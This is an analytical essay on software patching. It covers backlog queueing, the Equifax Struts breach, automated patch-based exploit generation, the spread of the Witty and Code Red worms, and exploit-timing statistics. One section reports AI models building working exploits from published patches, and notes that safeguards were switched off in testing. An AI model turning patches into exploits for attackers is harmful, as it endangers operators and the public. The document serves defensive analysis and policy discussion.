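An operator can carry out every step properly and still fall behind. Suppose $\lambda$ patches arrive each week and the staff can handle $\mu$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ weeks is

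$$B(t) = B_0 + (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

where $B_0$ is the backlog at the start. If the staff take patches in order of arrival, a new one waits $B/\mu$ weeks. An invented team that can handle 50 patches a week and starts with no backlog would fare as follows:

| Patches arriving per week | Backlog after one year | Wait for a patch that joins then |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 260 | 5 weeks |
| 75 | 1,300 | 26 weeks |
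| 110 | 3,120 | 62 weeks |

At 55 patches a week, the team is only 10% over its capacity, and it may be months before anyone notices a problem. But the wait grows by about five weeks each year.

Patches can be delayed even when fewer arrive than the team can handle, because they come in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals and random handling times, a patch takes an average of $1/(\mu - \lambda)$ weeks from arrival to completion, where $\mu$ is the number of patches the team can handle per week and $\lambda$ is the average number that arrive. For a team with a capacity of 50, that is about a day and a half when 45 arrive each week, a week when 49 arrive, and ten weeks when 49.9 arrive. A manager who keeps the team fully busy to save money will therefore get long delays.

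Ranking patches changes the order of the queue without shortening it. If 5 of the 55 weekly patches go to the front, they hardly wait, and the whole backlog builds up among the other 50. This is sensible if the ranking is right, but a flaw that looked minor can stay near the back for a year, and attackers may start exploiting it in the meantime. To shrink the backlog, the team has to raise $\mu$, for example by automating installations, or lower $\lambda$ by retiring software.

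The number of new flaws reported each year has risen sharply. The 2017 figures given to the Subcommittee imply about 14,400 that year. By mid-November 2026, the year's count had passed 100,000, about seven times as many, or roughly 310 a day. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

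An operator's workload has probably grown less than these totals have. No organisation runs all the affected software, and Microsoft packs many fixes into one update, so 1,400 fixes don't require 1,400 installations. But a larger update changes more code at once, so an operator has more to test and more places to look when something breaks.

The maintainers who write patches also have a backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI systems have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in that ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although some of the others may have fixes that the ledger doesn't yet record. Operators have no patches to install for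 the flaws that remain unfixed, and each new fix will add to the operators' own backlog.

### Who bears the cost of a delay

An operator that installs a patch pays for the staff time and risks an outage. If it delays and an attack follows, other people may bear much of the harm. A machine infected by a worm attacks other people's machines, and a breach at a company that holds data about the public can expose the people in its records. Lenders and other firms send Equifax information about their customers, who never chose Equifax and can't easily take their records elsewhere.

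Under US law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an "unfair" practice, one that could cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid. *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), a report by the Democratic staffs of the House Oversight and Science Committees, puts Equifax's failure to patch in this category. It also points out that the FTC could not fine a company for a first offense of this kind, only for breaking a settlement reached afterwards. A company deciding how much to spend on patching therefore had little to fear from the FTC until after a breach.

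In the three years before the breach, Equifax spent about 3% of its operating revenue on cybersecurity, less than it paid out in dividends. This figure alone doesn't show that the company spent too little, since the Democratic staffs give no comparable figure for Experian or TransUnion. The testimony of Equifax's managers is stronger evidence of the company's priorities. The chief information officer, whose department installed the patches, called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down". The head of the team that tracked vulnerabilities said that "security wasn't first" before the breach.

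### What Equifax's auditors found in 2015

Equifax adopted its first standalone patching policy in April 2015. The policy gave staff 48 hours to install a critical patch, 30 days for a high-risk one, 90 days for a medium one and up to a year for the rest. That October, internal auditors reported on how well the policy was working.

The auditors found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed. Over 1,000 were on about 1,150 machines that outsiders could reach, and over 7,500 were on about 22,000 internal machines. The Subcommittee describes all of them as more than 90 days overdue, but by the auditors' own percentages, about 75% of the external vulnerabilities and 93% of the internal ones were over 90 days old, or roughly 7,700 in total.

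Most of the items in Equifax's backlog were old, and the manager in charge of tracking vulnerabilities said it was still "a couple years' long" in early 2017. When the Subcommittee asked about the total, the company's former chief security officer played it down, saying that such numbers fluctuate and that the nature of each flaw matters more. That is a fair point about any single count, but passing fluctuations don't explain why so many of the items were old.

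The auditors also found that Equifax had no complete inventory and ran what they called an "honor system". The staff who installed patches told the security team when they had finished, and the security team then ran a scan. If the scan found nothing, everyone assumed the patch was in place or the flaw had never been there. Staff waited for a scan or a warning before patching, instead of installing patches as they came out. The deadlines did not depend on how important a machine was, so a high-risk patch could wait 30 days on a critical server.

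Management promised to introduce automated tools by the end of 2016 and complete the inventory by 30 June 2017, but missed both dates. The auditors never formally followed up.

### The Struts flaw at Equifax, March to September 2017

The Apache Software Foundation disclosed the Struts flaw on 7 March 2017. Anyone who sent a suitable request to an affected web application could run commands on its server. According to Mandiant, a researcher had published working exploit code four days before the patch came out, and people with little knowledge of computers could have adapted it.

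The US government's computer emergency team sent out a warning on 8 March, and Equifax's security staff received it that day. On 9 March they emailed it to more than 400 employees, telling them to patch within 48 hours. The ranking step had worked, since the flaw had the highest possible severity score and Equifax treated it as critical.

The email did not reach a developer responsible for Equifax's online dispute portal, a website where people could challenge errors in their credit reports. The developer knew that the portal used Struts but wasn't on the mailing list. A senior manager above the developer was on the list but didn't forward the email. Equifax left developers to sign up for software makers' notices themselves, and this one hadn't subscribed to Apache's. Of the more than 400 recipients, only the employee in Spain replied.

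In *Data Protection* (2018), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems on 10 March, before the 48 hours were up, and found the portal's vulnerable server. They used an exploit to get in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. GAO relied on what Equifax and its consultants reported and didn't check the company's security controls itself.

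Equifax's security staff meanwhile prepared rules to detect and block attempts to exploit the flaw. Cisco's threat researchers had published a suitable rule on 7 March. Equifax planned to install its rules on 11 March, but system problems delayed this until 14 March, four days after the 10 March intrusion. The rules blocked a significant number of attempts on the day they were installed.

The security team also scanned for vulnerable copies of Struts with more than one tool and found none. One scanner had not searched the subdirectory that held the portal's copy. TransUnion's security chief said it was widely known in 2017 that standard scanners had trouble detecting Struts, so the problem was not unique to Equifax. TransUnion could use its inventory to find out whom to ask about Struts. Equifax took the lack of findings as a good sign, and its former chief security officer assumed that the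 patch had been installed.

Equifax discussed the flaw at its monthly security meetings in March and April. The slides didn't carry over unresolved items from the month before, and the flaw seems to have been left off the agenda after April. Equifax failed at the first two steps, knowing what it ran and getting the news to the right person, and its verification then did not reveal the failure. It never reached the deployment stage, where Dissanayake and colleagues found most delays. A study of late patching tasks would have missed this case because nobody at Equifax had opened a task for the portal.

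The theft began on 13 May. Attackers entered through the portal and searched for personal data on other systems. Equifax discovered them on 29 July, took the portal offline the next day and patched the flaw in the week after 2 August. It told the public on 7 September. GAO says the attack lasted about 76 days before discovery and the Subcommittee says 78, while the dates given here make it 77.

The portal was open to attack for 145 days, from the disclosure until Equifax took it offline. If it ran on a single server, that is only 145 machine-days of exposure, but that server gave access to the records of almost half the country.

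### How the attackers got from one website to 51 databases

The portal needed only three databases, but the attackers used it to reach 48 more that had nothing to do with disputes. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that employees had saved in a shared file store. Equifax had also not separated its systems from one another. This separation, called segmentation, would have let the portal connect only to the databases it needed. According to the Subcommittee, Equifax deliberately left its systems unsegmented to keep its business running efficiently.

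The attackers ran about 9,000 database queries, far more than the portal normally needed, and Equifax had set no limit on queries. They took the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt it. The certificate for the portal had expired, so the device let the traffic through uninspected. The expired certificate may also be why the blocking rules of 14 March didn't stop the attackers in May.

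The official reports give different dates for the certificate's expiry. The Subcommittee says it expired in November 2016, eight months before Equifax replaced it. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, which would be July 2016 counting from the start of the theft or September 2016 counting from its discovery. On either account, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic at any point during the theft.

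On the evening of 29 July, Equifax staff installed 74 new certificates, including the portal's. Almost immediately, they saw suspicious traffic to an address in China, where the company did no business. They blocked that address, but saw similar traffic to another the next day and shut the portal down. That they noticed the traffic so quickly suggests that with a valid certificate, Equifax could have caught the theft in its early days, even without the patch. Equifax was not unusual in this respect, as neither competitor had a written policy for managing certificates in 2017.

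Estimates of the number of victims also differ, mostly because Equifax kept revising its own. It reported 143 million American victims in September 2017 and raised the figure to 145.5 million in October. In March 2018 it added about 2.4 million people whose names and partial driving-licence details the attackers had taken, bringing the total to almost 148 million. Five months later, GAO reported at least 145.5 million victims in the United States and nearly a million abroad.

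### The email that a manager didn't forward

Richard Smith, Equifax's chief executive at the time of the breach, told Congress in October 2017 that an employee had failed to pass on the order to patch and that a scanner had then missed the flaw. The first half of his account led to a popular story that one person's mistake caused the breach.

If the manager had forwarded the email, the developer would have known that the warning applied to the portal. The head of the vulnerability team said that staff usually dealt with urgent warnings within 48 hours. They would therefore probably have patched the portal in March, and the attackers could not have used that route in May.

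Equifax's process allowed one unforwarded warning email to leave a public website vulnerable for months. The security team sent such a warning every one to two months. If a diligent manager forwards 95% of them, the chance of missing at least one in nine is 37%. In a company with many teams, someone is almost certain to miss one. Equifax needed a way to notice a missed warning, such as an inventory that listed the portal, a rule that someone must respond for each application, or an agenda that kept the item open until they did. Auditors had told management about the missing inventory and the weak checks seventeen months earlier.

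The manager's mistake also doesn't explain the size of the theft. Other people had let the certificate expire, stored passwords in plain text and left the databases connected. Without those failures, the attackers might have reached only the portal and its three databases, and Equifax might have noticed them within days.

Most of the current and former Equifax staff the Subcommittee interviewed thought the security team had responded appropriately, and two said people at other companies had told them the breach could have happened there too. Each team had done roughly what its procedures required. The security team sent the warning, ran its scans and installed its filters, and then considered the patch the IT department's job. The chief information officer, who ran the IT department, believed that checking the installation was the security team's job, and said he had never been told of the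 flaw.

### The 48-hour deadline

The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable", and Equifax acknowledged that it should have patched within 48 hours. Whether meeting that deadline would have prevented the breach depends on when the 48 hours began.

Equifax's policy counted from the release of the patch, so the deadline was 9 March, the day the email went out. Installing the patch by then would have kept out the intruders who ran commands on the server on 10 March. Staff who counted from the email instead had until 11 March, so an organisation that counted this way could have met its own deadline and still been broken into.

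No theft has been reported from the March intrusion. GAO treats the May attack as a separate incident, and Equifax told the Subcommittee that the Struts flaw made it possible. This suggests that the May attackers still needed the flaw. If so, patching on 11 March would have stopped them. The official accounts don't establish whether the same people were behind both intrusions. If the first intruders had left a hidden way back in, Equifax would also have had to find and remove it.

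So patching within 48 hours would very probably have prevented this theft, but so would patching on any day before 13 May, 67 days after the disclosure. Equifax had a far stricter deadline than it needed and missed it because nobody knew that it applied to the portal. Its competitors allowed themselves more time:

| Company | Shortest deadline in its policy | When it dealt with the Struts flaw |
|---|---|---|
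| Equifax | 48 hours | The portal in August 2017, after the theft |
| TransUnion | 7 days | Some copies within days, the last by August 2018 |
| Experian | 15 days for systems facing the internet | US applications by 24 October 2017 |

Experian put filters in place within two days of the announcement and hired a security firm to look for vulnerable copies of Struts. The firm scanned on 16 March and found a server that attackers could have exploited. Experian cut it off from the internet and then patched it. TransUnion also used filters to protect systems that were waiting for a patch, though it needed weeks to deploy them. Some of its slowest patches were for machines that outsiders couldn't reach.

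Neither company reported a breach through Struts, but the comparison can't prove that their methods protected them. The Subcommittee found no indication that anyone had tried to attack them through the flaw, and Experian still had an exploitable server nine days after the disclosure. If the people who scanned Equifax on 10 March had found that server first, they might have broken into Experian too, despite its inventory and working patching process.

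## How a published patch helps attackers

The people who broke into Equifax's server on 10 March 2017 could use exploit code that a researcher had already published. Without published exploit code, an attacker can start from the patch. The vendor has to change the flawed code to fix it, and anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them. Most of a large program stays the same between security updates, so the attacker can search a few changed places instead of the whole program.

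Someone who examines the change can often learn what was wrong as well as where. In the invented file-sharing program, the new version checks the length of incoming file names. Someone who finds that check can infer that the old version accepted names of any length and that long ones were dangerous. If the program is open source, the changes are public, often with comments explaining them. Commercial vendors usually ship only machine code, which is harder to read, but security specialists have long had tools for comparing two versions of it.

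A vendor can't get a patch to its customers without also giving it to any attacker who runs the program. Customers who don't install it promptly risk being attacked through the flaw it fixes. The attacker still has to work out which input triggers the flaw, make that input do something useful to them, and deliver it to a vulnerable machine. For most of the history of software, this took a skilled person days or weeks.

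### Exploits from five Microsoft patches

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They explain the idea with a toy program that reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The sum can only reach $2^{32} - 1$ before it starts again from zero, so the three largest inputs give a sum of 0 or 2, and the program reserves far too little memory. Someone trying inputs at random would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to find one of these. The patched version adds a check that the sum is larger than the input. Only those three inputs fail the check, so an attacker can work out from it exactly which inputs to use against the unpatched version.

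The team's software looked for added checks of this kind, calculated an input that would fail them, and tried that input on the unpatched program. It produced exploits for all five Microsoft programs in the study, including three for which the team knew of no public exploit. The quickest took 28 seconds, including comparing the two versions, and none needed much more than six minutes.

The method worked only for flaws that the vendor had fixed by adding a check. If the programmers had reserved more memory instead, there would have been no check to fail. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), by the security consultancy Errata Security, makes the more basic objection that the results weren't working exploits and that the software automated only one of many steps. This is partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made a program break a safety rule as an exploit,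 and for three of the five flaws the first result was only a crash. They had to launch the attack repeatedly before they could take control. But another of their exploits read protected files on a web server, which is all an attacker would want from that flaw.

Brumley and colleagues anticipated such doubts and argued that defenders should assume the worst about attackers' abilities and treat anyone who has a patch as having an exploit. They cited measurements showing that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the addresses that use Windows Update to check it for patches. An attacker who needed only minutes to turn a patch into an exploit could attack many machines before their owners had a chance to install the patch.

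### The Witty worm, March 2004

Four years earlier, users had little more than a day to install a patch before the Witty worm appeared. On 8 March 2004 the security firm eEye found a flaw in firewall products sold by Internet Security Systems (ISS). The two companies disclosed it ten days later, when ISS had fixed versions ready. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, date the first copy of the worm to 8:45 p.m. Pacific time the next day, a Friday. It infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies to random addresses, overwrote a random piece of its own disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed. After twelve hours, half the infected machines had stopped sending copies, and Shannon and Moore believe this was mainly because the worm had wrecked them.

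Earlier worms had appeared weeks after disclosure, and many victims didn't know what software they were running. Witty infected people who had taken the precaution of installing a firewall, and it got in through that firewall. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on end users to patch security holes was no longer viable.

It isn't clear that the worm's author learned of the flaw from the patch. Witty infected 110 machines within ten seconds, and Shannon and Moore put the odds of a single copy doing this by chance below 1 in $10^{607}$. They inferred that the author had started with a list of vulnerable machines or had already broken into some, which would suggest preparation. Errata Security (2014) disputes this. It says the US Defense Department owned a fifth of all internet addresses and was using the vulnerable products to monitor perhaps half of them. A monitoring machine reads traffic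 meant for other machines, so about one random packet in ten could have infected one. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumes that a packet had to reach a vulnerable machine's own address. If Errata Security is right, the worm could have spread this fast without a list, and the author may have built it in a day.

### Exploits written by AI models

By 2025, general-purpose language models could help turn a patch into an exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a security researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and write a demonstration exploit. Similarly, one of the paper's two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their public descriptions and the history of changes to the code. In both cases, a specialist was directing the model.

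In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic still judged its models much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser, but Anthropic got it to turn them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did far better on the same test. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), its skill at building exploits and linking them into complete attacks was one of the main reasons Anthropic didn't make it generally available.

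Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, then tested Anthropic's models on flaws that vendors had already patched. They call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". Mythos Preview built 8 exploits that ran arbitrary code from 18 recent Firefox patches, without human help. Anthropic reports that it also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model had Firefox's source code but not Windows's, yet its success rates were similar (44% and 38%), so keeping the source secret doesn't seem to have protected Windows much. The Windows attacks require the attacker to already have some access to the machine, which a worm like Witty didn't need.

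Mythos Preview built exploits for known vulnerabilities in hours, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, and sometimes in minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

The model failed on more than half of the patches, but an attacker can use whichever exploits work. If the model has an independent 40% chance of producing an exploit from each patch, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one from five patches. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. Scarce expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other step, but it largely no longer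 does.

### Why slow patchers may lose most

Murphy and Stone ask what this means for "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Such firms are common. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Most trailing-edge organizations have escaped serious attacks, and Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled attackers are scarce and choose more rewarding victims. AI could remove this protection by doing the skilled work, letting less capable people launch attacks, and disguising the habits that investigators use to identify attackers. Murphy and Stone also expect exploits to appear sooner after a vulnerability is disclosed.

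Easier attacks and faster exploit development affect slow patchers differently. Suppose a machine is attacked on average once per 1,000 days in which it is vulnerable and an exploit exists. The table shows the expected number of attacks on a machine patched on day 20 and on one patched on day 365.

| Situation | Patched on day 20 | Patched on day 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit ready on day 10 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
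| Exploit ready on day 1 | 0.019 | 0.364 |
| Exploit ready on day 10, attacks three times as frequent | 0.030 | 1.065 |

A faster exploit adds the same nine days of exposure to both machines. This nearly doubles the risk for the faster patcher but hardly changes it for the slower one, who was already exposed for most of the year. Tripling the number of attacks adds 0.02 attacks for the faster patcher and 0.71 for the slower one. The claim that slow patchers are harmed most therefore depends on attacks becoming easier and more frequent.

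Murphy and Stone infer that attackers are short of labour from the large number of vulnerable firms that nobody has attacked. But attackers also have to make money from a victim, and an exploit that takes little work to write doesn't make a small firm any more able to pay a ransom. If these firms have been spared because attacking them is unprofitable, attacks may increase less than Murphy and Stone expect.

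Murphy and Stone also consider how AI could help defenders. For instance, it could keep an inventory of a company's machines, which might have found Equifax's forgotten portal. But every company's network is different, so these tools are expensive to install, and the firms that need them most are the least likely to pay. AI can also write patches faster, but they don't consider this the bottleneck, because vendors already meet Project Zero's deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reports to them.

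### A mean of minus seven days

Attackers already appear to be faster than patches, judging by a widely repeated figure. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google-owned Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

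The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so it says nothing about how soon a newly patched flaw is likely to be attacked, if it ever is. It also combines zero-days, which always have a negative time to exploit when the count starts from the patch, with n-days, which have a positive one. If $p$ is the share of zero-days, and $\bar{Z}$ and $\bar{N}$ are the mean times for the two kinds, the overall mean is

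$$\bar{T} = p\,\bar{Z} + (1 - p)\,\bar{N}$$

Kutscher doesn't give these components for 2025. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), posted on Google's security forum, reports that Mandiant examined 138 exploited flaws for 2023, 97 of them zero-days and 41 n-days. Suppose the mix was the same in 2025, and attackers took an average of 20 days to exploit the n-days. For the overall mean to be −7 days, they must have begun exploiting the zero-days an average of about 18 days before a patch. If the share of zero-days then rose from 70% to 80%, the mean would drop to about −11 days, even though nobody had exploited a patch any faster.

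A few extreme cases can have the same effect unless the analysts remove them. Moving the mean of 138 cases from −1 to −7 days takes a total of 828 days. Three zero-days that each ran for 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitras's study, would be more than enough.

The most recent figures also tend to be too low. Mandiant's analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023 was published in October 2024, so it couldn't include any that attackers first exploited in 2025 or 2026. Of the n-days it did include, attackers exploited nearly all within six months of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

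AI probably had little to do with the fall to −7. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures, and doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became a direct result of AI. Mandiant's data end in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show what has happened since.

Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, found that the average time from disclosure to observed exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 in six years, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of flaws take far longer than the rest.

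| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Presumably disclosure | Listing by CISA | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
| TechRadar, on Flashpoint | Disclosure | Observed exploitation | Average 44 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* | Disclosure | Earliest dated evidence of exploitation | Median 298 days, leaving out flaws exploited before disclosure |

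### Which came first, the patch or the attack

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used public records to try to establish whether each flaw was patched or exploited first. They found 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, but only 590 of these also had a dated patch. They excluded 135 because a catalogue had added them in bulk, and another 89 because both dates fell on the same day and the order was unknown. Of the remaining 366, the evidence of a patch came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and the evidence of exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

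Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that their dates don't establish the true order in either group. Most of the exploitation dates are days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 March, the vendor patches it on 10 March and a catalogue lists it on 20 March, the flaw appears in the data as patched ten days before exploitation, though it was a zero-day. The data therefore don't establish that 84% of exploited flaws are n-days, which would be the opposite of what Mandiant's sample suggests.

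The patch dates can be late too. Many record when a distributor such as Red Hat released its own package, which can be months after the original developers' fix. If the developers fixed a flaw on 1 March, a catalogue listed it as exploited on 5 March and Red Hat released its fix on 12 March, the flaw would count as exploited a week before the patch. Of the 59 flaws in the exploitation-first group, 50 have a catalogue listing as their exploitation date and 42 have a Red Hat fix as their patch date.

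Bulk additions can distort the dates by years. CISA opened its list on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws, many of which attackers had been using long before. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one of their own data feeds had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. These records had supplied 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. After they corrected the error, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

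### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4% in 2026, Loupia reported, even as the number of new flaws doubled. The number of exploited flaws therefore doubled too, with about 1,400 among the first 100,000 of 2026. Murphy and Stone argue that attackers have more flaws available than they have people to exploit them. If so, the share should rise as exploits get easier to develop. It hadn't by mid-November, but many of the year's flaws were only weeks or months old, and AI tools are adding flaws to the catalogue that may be of little use to attackers.

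The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit varies widely between firms' counts. Rapid7 puts it at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. It counted 146 exploited flaws in 2025, all with severity scores of 7 or higher, which implies a total of about 18,000. That is well below the number of flaws disclosed that year, so Rapid7 seems to have divided by the number of severe flaws alone. Google's count of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 is about a tenth of the number that VulnCheck's share implies. Each firm sees only the attacks that its own sensors, customers and sources reveal.

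### What faster installation can prevent

Faster patching can protect the later targets of a zero-day, though not the first ones. The three flaws that came up most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days at first. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share files. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited it before Microsoft's patches shipped in late July 2025, and three more afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software after SAP had patched it. An operator who installed these patches at once would have been safe from the later groups, unless an earlier one had already broken in. In the statistics, such a flaw counts once, as a zero-day, however many people attackers hit after the patch.

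Faster installation can prevent attacks on n-days, but only if the patch has reached the operator. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) found that n-days worked like zero-days on Android because patches took so long to reach users. A phone owner whose manufacturer hasn't released an update is as exposed as if no patch existed, while attackers can study the published fix.

A patch can also lead attackers to flaws that it doesn't fix. Programmers tend to repeat their mistakes, so attackers who see an error fixed in one place may look for it elsewhere. Murphy and Stone think this happened with SharePoint, where attacks on an unpatched flaw began days after Microsoft had patched a similar one.

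### Whether to hold back the details

In the early days, vendors and the people who found flaws often published everything they knew, sometimes including a demonstration exploit. Errata Security recalls that this angered people who were attacked before they could patch. Vendors' notices now usually give the affected versions, a severity score and a short description. They leave out exploit code, partly to slow attackers down.

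Some evidence supports withholding exploit code until a patch is ready. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2026), a reissue of older research, found that exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. The evidence for withholding code at other times is weaker. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's analysis of 2023 found no consistent relationship between the release of a public exploit and the start of attacks.

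Brumley and colleagues considered three defenses. A vendor could hide what had changed by scrambling the new version so that every part looked different from the old one, but this might slow the program down, and attackers would build better comparison tools. It could also send out the patch encrypted, wait until most machines had downloaded it, and then broadcast a short key that let everyone install it at once. Machines that were switched off would miss the key, and everyone would have to wait longer for the fix. Finally, users' machines could pass the patch to one another so that it spread faster.

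Encrypting a patch and releasing the key later removes the head start an attacker gets from receiving the patch first. This would help a home computer that updates itself within a day, but it would do little for an organisation that takes 87 days to patch, the median Moody's reported for known exploited flaws. An attacker could start work as soon as the key was released and still have nearly three months before the organisation installed the patch.

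Secrecy also keeps information from defenders. An operator who knows only that an update "improves security" can't tell whether to install it before others. Without details, security firms can't write filters to protect machines that have to wait for the patch, scanner makers can't test for the flaw, and investigators don't know what traces an attack would have left. Cisco was able to publish a blocking rule for the Struts flaw on the day it was disclosed because the details were public. If a model can build an exploit from the patch in hours, a vague notice mainly hinders the people who rely on notices, most of whom are defenders.

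Whether to publish ready-made exploit code is a harder question. Operators don't need it to install a patch, and even unskilled attackers can use it immediately. But defenders use it to check that a patch or filter works, and withholding it protects people less as AI models get better at writing exploits.

Open-source projects have less choice, since their fixes can become public before users can install them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give an example of a fix that attackers could read in a project's code before it was part of any release. A project can avoid this by keeping the fix private until release day, but then outsiders who might notice that it is incomplete can't review it beforehand.

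## How worms grow, and why SQL Slammer took ten minutes

An attacker with a working exploit can use it on one victim at a time, or build it into a worm that makes every infected machine scan for more victims. The worm's speed depends mainly on how many addresses each infected machine tries per second and how many vulnerable machines there are.

### The growth model

Suppose $N$ machines on the internet are vulnerable to a worm. Each infected machine sends $r$ probes per second to addresses it picks at random, where a probe is an attempt to infect the machine at one address. In the early 2000s internet addresses were 32 bits long, which allows for $2^{32}$ of them, or about 4.3 billion. A random probe therefore has a chance of $N/2^{32}$ of reaching a vulnerable machine, and the contact rate is

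$$\beta = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

If $i$ is the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm so far, then a share $i$ of these contacts is wasted on machines that already have it. Each infected machine gains $\beta(1-i)$ new victims per unit of time, so the infected share grows at the rate

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1-i)$$

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived this equation for the Code Red worm. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues took the same equation from epidemiology, where it describes an infection from which nobody recovers. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

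$$i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta(t-T)}}{1+e^{\beta(t-T)}}$$

$T$ is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Long before $T$, nearly every contact infects a new machine, and the number of infected machines doubles every $\ln 2/\beta$. When half the machines are infected, half the contacts reach machines that already have the worm, and at 90% infection, nine in ten do. Going from 10% to 90% takes about $4.4/\beta$, or a little over six of those doubling times.

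The model assumes that all infected machines probe at the same rate, that any of them can reach any address, and that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak. It also describes only an average outbreak. A worm that happens to find a few victims early stays ahead of the average. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the fastest 5% of runs.

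### Code Red, with and without a random seed

The security firm eEye disclosed the flaw behind Code Red on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The worm's first version appeared on 12 July and did little damage because of a mistake in how it picked addresses. It picked them using a formula that generates "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and every copy of this version used the same seed. All the copies tried the same lists of addresses in the same order, so a new copy mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. According to Staniford and colleagues, this version spread linearly and never infected many machines.

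At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version with a random seed began to spread. In *Code-Red*, Moore and colleagues report exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30, with a peak of about 2,000 new victims per minute. Growth was already slowing when the worm's built-in date check stopped it at midnight, after it had infected 359,104 machines. Restarting a machine cleared the worm from memory but left the flaw in place. That day, so many infected machines were sending probes that some computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

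Each infected machine sent about 11 probes per second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a contact rate of 3.3 per hour. But the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to the actual growth has a rate of only 1.6 per hour, and Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 from another site's data. The size of the peak supports the lower figures. In the model, new infections come fastest when half the machines have the worm, at a rate of $\beta N/4$. That is about 2,400 per minute for a rate of 1.6 per hour and about 5,000 for 3.3. (The main monitoring data stopped at about the time of the peak, so the 2,000 is approximate.)

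The formula probably gives too high a rate because 359,000 is the number of machines infected at some point during the day, and fewer were switched on at any one time. When the worm returned in August, Moore and colleagues saw the number of infected machines rise at about 8 a.m. local time and fall as people went home. They concluded that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

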